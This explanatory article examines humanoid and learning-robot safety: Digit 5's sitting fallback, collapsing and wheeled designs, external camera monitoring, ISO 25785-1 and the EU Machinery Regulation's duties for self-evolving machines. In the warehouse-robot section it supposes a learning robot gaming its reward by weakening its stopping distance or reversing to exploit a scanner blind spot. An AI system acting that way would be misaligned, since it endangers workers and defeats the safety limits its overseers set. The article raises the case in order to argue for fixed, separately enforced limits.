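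Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and currently work at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. This is evidence that they can do the job, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so the hours are little evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect and respond to people. Even 65,000 hours among people without a dangerous failure would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, rates above about 46 dangerous failures per million hours, while performance level d requires fewer than one per million hours.

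Digit 5 had not been independently certified when Agility unveiled it. techAU reports that Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year. The chip designer NVIDIA, whose hardware the robot uses to detect people, says its own laboratory is inspecting Digit's safety software before a third party gives the final certification. That inspection is useful, but it does not replace independent certification because NVIDIA is a supplier.

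Agility can also assume more about the people near Digit 5 than a company selling robots for homes could. It chose factories and warehouses partly because it could check its assumptions about the people and spaces there. It says robots serving the public would need much more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence.

### Avoid, stop or sit

Suppose a worker carries a box down a warehouse aisle towards Digit 5. If the robot is going to walk around her, she needs to know on which side. If it is going to stop, she can walk around it, and if it is going to sit, she should keep clear of its legs until it has finished. A colleague following close behind the robot also has to judge what it will do, and may not be able to see her.

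The robot's choice between the responses could be hard to predict even if each response is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot stops for anyone between two and four metres away and sits for anyone closer. Its distance estimates have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. If a worker stands 2.1 metres away, the robot will sit 37 per cent of the time and stay standing the rest. She cannot see any difference between these occasions because only the robot's measurement differs.

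A robot can reduce this problem by using a wider margin before it stands up again, or by announcing its choice early enough. Reports differ on how much Digit 5's signals convey. Claims Journal says that they warn people when the robot is about to move, while techAU's account suggests that they indicate what it will do. If a tone means only that the robot is about to move, a worker who hears it still has to guess whether the robot will sidestep or squat.

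All of the responses rely on detection. If the robot mistakes a person for a stack of boxes, it may carry on working without warning them. The opposite mistake is safer, but the robot may sit down for no visible reason. If sitting and getting up again took 12 seconds and happened 30 times an hour, the robot would lose a tenth of its working time.

Agility has a strong commercial reason to accept some loss. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, 150 enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

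People may also misread the fallback. Tangermann describes the robot as cowering "in apparent fear", although it is only lowering its centre of mass. The tea makers in the reaching study thought that a randomly planned arm had tricked them, so a worker might well think a kneeling robot is broken and walk over to help. Some people will presumably find the fallback entertaining. The cafeteria patron kept stepping in front of a robot even though it only turned on the spot, and a humanoid that drops to its knees would give people more reason to do the same.

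Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams have to define in advance the states an autonomous robot may end up in when it loses permission to continue. "Stopped" is too vague for a humanoid, because the instructions would have to specify whether it should stand or sit, what it should do with its load, and what should happen if someone is already where its knees would go.

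### Collapsing inwards or staying on wheels

Neura Robotics, a German company, takes a different approach with its two-legged 4NE1, which weighs about 80 kilograms. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

If a humanoid can be made to crumple when its power is cut, its fall should be much easier to plan for. A rigid robot 1.75 metres tall could land anywhere in a circle of about 9.6 square metres, while one that crumpled within half a metre of its feet would need only 0.8 square metres. Bystanders would not have to guess which way it would fall, though somebody holding its arm could still get hurt.

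But this is the founder's description, and the method's reliability depends on the fault. A stuck knee may prevent the leg from folding, and after a complete loss of power the robot can't steer its collapse, so its joints would have to fold the right way on their own. A robot could need both Digit's behaviour and that of Neura's 4NE1, since Digit sits because it has detected a person and 4NE1 collapses because it has failed to keep its balance.

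Putting a humanoid on wheels can avoid the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the same newspaper, "It will not fall." Bloomberg describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

Even a wheeled robot can tip if it brakes too hard. In a simple model, its rear wheels begin to lift when the braking rate exceeds *gb*/*h*, where *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *b* is 0.3 metres and *h* is 0.4 metres (invented values), the limit is about 7.4 metres per second squared. If the robot lifts a box to a high shelf and its centre of mass rises to 0.8 metres, the limit halves. Designers can account for this by limiting speed when the arms are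 up, which is easier than making a biped safe without power, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or cross some uneven ground.

### Cameras that watch the robot from outside

A robot on the far side of a shelf can't see a worker approaching the corner, but a camera on the ceiling might. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, a safety system that combines computing hardware and software, includes a design for such external monitoring:

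1. Software tracks people and vehicles in images from cameras around the site and reports events, such as someone entering a loading area.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the software learned from.
3. Another program combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A decision program on an isolated part of the chip can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute the robot's own safety functions.

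NVIDIA's reason for muting is that an autonomous forklift inside a lorry trailer may misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles, then crawl or stop. If external cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own sensors so that it can work at full speed. The system turns the sensors back on when a worker enters the area, the lights go out or steam obscures a camera.

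Used this way, the cameras replace a layer of protection instead of adding one. Suppose the robot's sensors miss one person in 1,000 and the external cameras miss one in 100. If both are active and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same person once in 100,000 times. With the robot's sensors muted, one person in 100 is missed. The two systems' mistakes may not be independent, since dim light can affect both.

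If the system discards a late report that a worker has entered the area, it must not continue to treat the area as empty. NVIDIA's monitor checks for lost connections, but the design is safe only if a delayed message triggers the fallback as reliably as a blocked lens does.

The forklift can stop when it receives a warning, but a humanoid must respond to the same signal with a controlled stop or by moving into a seated position. NVIDIA describes Digit's onboard detection of people but does not describe muting the robot's own sensors. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has turned to another company, FORT Robotics, for an outside layer of protection. This includes a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, as well as systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't provide.

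External cameras would probably make Digit safer at corners but harder for some people to anticipate. A worker beside the robot might see it sit down for a colleague two aisles away whom the worker can't see. If a camera failed, the robot might also behave differently in the same aisle, which workers might not expect unless they were alerted.

### A standard for robots that need power to balance

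Existing standards do not fully cover machines like Digit. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, Britain's standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Agility proposed the standard to ISO, according to Automation World, and is helping to write it. That gives the company influence over the rules for its own product, though ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

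The standard covers industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", which includes two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled machines that balance themselves. The committee chose this physical property instead of defining a humanoid because its members could not easily agree on how many arms or legs one should have or whether it could have wheels. Dexmate's robot would presumably fall outside the standard if its base stays upright without power.

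ISO approved the project in May 2025 and set a 36-month schedule, with publication due around May 2028. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS) lists *ISO/WD 25785-1* as a working draft in June 2025. The text is now a committee draft, which ISO says the committee is reviewing, so its requirements can still change. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version.

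The draft covers only industrial environments. According to DIN's notice, it also does not cover the hazards of extreme climates, freezers, explosive atmospheres or loads such as molten metal. A humanoid in a hospital or a home would need other rules.

The draft's stated scope depends on how a robot keeps its balance and does not distinguish learned policies from ordinary programs. Much of the work on AI is happening elsewhere. Agility names ISO/IEC TS 22440 as the standard most relevant to its use of AI in safety functions. The company wants developers to measure how well their models perform, detect when they fail, and keep monitoring them after deployment in case conditions change. ISO has also set up a working group on datasets for humanoids, and the standards director Carole Franklin expects it to discuss the data needed to make AI-based humanoids safe and reliable.

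This division makes some sense, because a fall is dangerous whatever software caused it. But Digit 5 decides to sit using AI that recognises people, so testing only the sitting movement would miss an important way the fallback can fail. The two standards will need to be coordinated on how that recognition triggers the movement.

Agility plans general sales of Digit 5 before ISO publishes the standard. Research has also lagged. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

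### A kick in China and a dance in a restaurant

Two humanoid incidents spread widely online in 2026. In one, a robot kicked a small child during a performance in China. In the other, a robot danced out of control in a restaurant. The Wall Street Journal mentioned both without giving a cause for either or saying whether anyone was injured. Possible causes include a faulty program, a remote operator's mistake, a learned policy or a person standing where the routine needed clear space.

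Neither report describes a fall. Both robots were moving under power, so a better way of sitting down would have helped only if something had detected the problem and made the robot sit down in time. Cutting the power might have stopped the dance but dropped the robot on whoever was trying to control it. Both incidents also seem to be outside the scope of ISO 25785-1, because a restaurant and a public performance are not industrial environments.

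Humanoid makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. This is mildly reassuring, but it relies on what manufacturers have heard, and relatively few people have worked close to these machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of these robots went to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models, and Agility's robots worked behind barriers.

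A useful incident report would state who or what was controlling the robot, how close people were supposed to be, and what happened when somebody tried to stop it. Without those details, a factory manager who watches the video of the kick can't tell whether the same thing could happen in her factory.

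## The European Union's Machinery Regulation

Digit 5 will need a CE mark before it can go on sale in the European Union. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that puts the mark on a new machine will be declaring that the machine meets *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies directly in every member state. It covers factory arms and warehouse robots, but not motor vehicles, such as driverless taxis, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

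The Regulation sets several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These make some aspects of predictability legally binding, but the Regulation has no general requirement that machines be predictable.

### What the law requires of a machine that learns

Annex III sets out the health and safety requirements that machines have to meet. Five of them relate to predictability.

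| Duty | Closest kind of predictability |
|---|---|
| The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | Behavioural bound |
| The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither learning nor an operator may change settings or rules in a hazardous way | Behavioural bound |
| Safety software must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must last a year | None directly, but the data can show whether a bound held |
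| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | None directly, but a correction can restore a bound |
| The machine should communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way | Observer predictability |

The duty on safety limits applies to every machine, and the others apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

None of the five requires repeatability in general. Fixed safety limits should make a robot's emergency stops more consistent, but the robot may do its ordinary work differently every day. A correction can reduce repeatability, because it changes what the robot does in a familiar situation.

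The duty to communicate is also weaker than the bounds. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it applies only "where relevant".

Manufacturers must also predict how people will behave, because they have to design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Repeatedly cutting in front of a robot because it always stops could well be an example.

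### A warehouse robot that learns faster routes

Suppose a wheeled robot carries shelves from a storage area to packing stations and uses its journey times to learn which routes are quickest. (The robot and its figures are invented.)

The robot may learn which aisles are slow at ten in the morning, when to wait for a queue to clear and which shelf to fetch first. But the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen from the way the robot's behaviour is intended to evolve. If the quickest route at noon passes the canteen door, the manufacturer should have considered that the robot might learn to take that route. The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole, such as 40 robots that all learn the same shortcut.

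The edges of the permitted area, the top speed near people and the distance at which the robot stops for them must never change in a way that could be hazardous. A robot that stops when someone is 1.2 metres away would finish its rounds sooner if it stopped only at 0.8 metres, so learning software that rewards short journeys would reduce that distance if it could change the setting. The manufacturer can prevent this by keeping the limits in a separate controller that the learning software can't alter, like the safety shield on the factory arm.

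Fixed safety settings may not be enough to keep the robot safe. If its scanner has a blind spot at the back, the robot might learn that it crosses the packing area faster in reverse because it detects fewer people that way. It would then be more dangerous even though no safety setting had changed. The manufacturer would still be responsible, because the Regulation also requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations.

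The robot should signal its next turn early enough for operators to use the information. As examples of planned actions, the Regulation lists what the machine "is going to do and why". The reason may be hard to give, because a learned route can depend on thousands of past journeys. The robot might be able to truthfully display no more than "Usually faster at this hour", but a worker deciding where to step mostly needs to know which way the robot will turn.

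An assessor checking these duties could reasonably ask for:

- the risk assessment, with the permitted area, the safety limits and the learned changes that the manufacturer foresaw
- tests of robots that had already been learning for months, including in simulated warehouses where unsafe shortcuts save time
- evidence that the learning software cannot change the safety limits, including attempts to make it do so
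- samples of the recorded decisions, and a demonstration that staff can correct the robot while it is in use
- results from workers who had to forecast the robot's next move from its signals

The tests matter more than usual because the robot will keep changing after the assessment. An assessor cannot approve routes the robot has not yet learned, so approval has to be based mainly on the limits that stay fixed.

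The one-year rule covers only safety decisions, so the robot doesn't have to record why it chose a route. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions must run for five years after each upload. If a worker reported an injury after fourteen months, investigators might be able to find out which software the robot was running but not what it had detected. Both sets of data exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms, and the Regulation doesn't give the injured worker access to them.

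### Which machines need an outside assessor

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but those that make the product types in Part A of Annex I must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines a representative design, assesses the manufacturer's quality system or checks an individual machine.

Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but the outside assessment then covers only that system. If the warehouse robot learns its routes while a conventional scanner and a fixed rule stop it for people, the route learning alone would not require a notified body. The braking system would require one if the robot learned to tell people from pallets and braked accordingly.

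Part B, which includes devices that detect people, is less strict. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, the devices also need a notified body.

It is less clear how the Regulation treats a network that a manufacturer trains to recognise people and then freezes before sale. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", either in its general definitions or in Annex III. According to the *Q&A report machinery webinar* (2024) from CEN-CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies for machinery, the words "fully or partially" set no threshold, so any level of such behaviour counts. But this doesn't settle whether a network that has stopped learning still has self-evolving behaviour. Industry groups list the wording of these Part A entries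 among their concerns in *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*.

A frozen network is easier to assess, because the assessor can test the version customers will use. It can still fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the general-purpose robots' policies did, so outside assessment would be useful for a learned safety function whether or not it keeps learning.

Software updates may not need a new assessment either. Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. A planned update that only switched the side on which a robot passes people would not meet this definition. Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties.

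### How the Regulation fits with the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that need outside assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these requirements apply to machines.

Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors to leave the AI Act's framework in this way, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*.

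The change matters for predictability because the Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act's high-risk requirements address. How well the law deals with that risk in machines will depend on what the Commission writes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* makes a similar point about the whole reform, which aims to reorganise the obligations without removing them.

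The Omnibus also clarified what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system that only optimises performance has no safety function, so the warehouse robot's route learning would probably not qualify. It could still qualify if its failure would endanger people, for example because the robot had no independent way to stop.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the move. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. It argues that the reform leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until as late as August 2028.

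The gap comes more from the delay than from the move. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. Keeping machinery directly under the AI Act would therefore have protected forklift drivers sooner only if lawmakers had also kept the earlier timetable, under which all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The Confederation's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is also somewhat overstated, because the duty to record safety decisions would apply to the forklift if its AI counts as self-evolving. But that duty would not give the driver or the safety representative a right to see the record.

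Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that its system meets the matching requirements in Annex III. The Confederation replies that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. This objection is stronger than the one about timing, because poorly drafted new requirements could remain in force for years.

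### No number for predictability

The Regulation doesn't state how early a robot must signal a turn, how many people must understand the signal or how much the robot's behaviour may vary. A robot could count as communicating a planned action whether it flashes a light 0.3 seconds before a turn or shows an arrow on the floor 3 seconds before. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre in 0.3 seconds and nearly five metres in 3 seconds.

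A manufacturer might show that a signal is "comprehensible" by asking workers whether they understood it, but testing whether they can use it to predict what the robot will do would be better evidence.

The Regulation gives some further leeway when current technology can't meet a requirement, but the manufacturer must still come as close to the objective as possible. A two-legged robot may need this leeway, because the Regulation requires that a power failure never lead to a hazardous situation.

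### Bystanders and homes

The European Union defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A warehouse worker who only shares an aisle with a robot does not clearly belong to this group, and a hospital visitor almost certainly does not. Anyone in the danger zone is an "exposed person", but the duty to communicate planned actions does not mention exposed persons.

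Bystanders have other protection. The same provision calls for the machine to respond "adequately and appropriately" to people in general. If an operator can't make sure the danger zone is empty, and the machine can't prevent itself from starting while someone is there, the machine must warn people early enough for them to get clear. A manufacturer whose risk assessment shows that a sudden turn could injure a passer-by must also reduce that risk, possibly with a signal. But if no such hazard has been identified, bystanders have no explicit right to know what the robot is about to do.

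The movement space is easiest to define where walls, aisles and trained staff already limit what happens, but it can also be defined in a garden. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian newspaper's guide to the new rules for robot mowers, explains that a mower that learns must never leave its work area, so it can't extend its mowing to the pavement.

A general-purpose home robot might need to enter every room and do whatever the family asks. A manufacturer could define the space as "the home" and the task as "household chores", but those limits would allow the robot to carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler. Narrower limits, such as no hot liquids while a child is in the room, would protect people better, but the robot would have to recognise the child and the oil. Some home robots may fall outside the Regulation, because it excludes household appliances covered by the Union's rules for low-voltage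 or radio equipment.

### Waiting for the standards

The Regulation lacks numbers partly by design, because it sets objectives and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the measurements. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Union's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218's formula for the distance between a person and a robot arm is an example of how a standard can make a general duty measurable.

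A standard for robots' signals could similarly require, for example, that 90 of 100 untrained workers correctly identify the robot's next turn at least two seconds beforehand. Such a standard would be harder to write than a braking formula, because the result depends on who the workers are, what they can see and how long they have been around the robot.

The standards are still being drafted, which is late for anyone designing a robot now. The European Commission's *Standardisation request* lists the safety of self-evolving systems among the new requirements that standards must support. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), the Commission adopted the request in January 2025 and set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the first standards. CEN-CENELEC (2024) had already reported that drafters found some of the new requirements unclear and didn't know which hazard one requirement addressed.

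The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of the Commission's machinery experts, still describe the first decision to cite standards under the Regulation as upcoming. The meeting took place less than nine months before the Regulation applies. If the standards bodies miss their deadlines and no suitable standard is expected soon, the Commission may write its own specifications.

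The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until new standards are available, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of the art. The maker of the warehouse robot can find established methods for stopping distances, but it will have to choose its own test of whether workers can tell where the robot is going.
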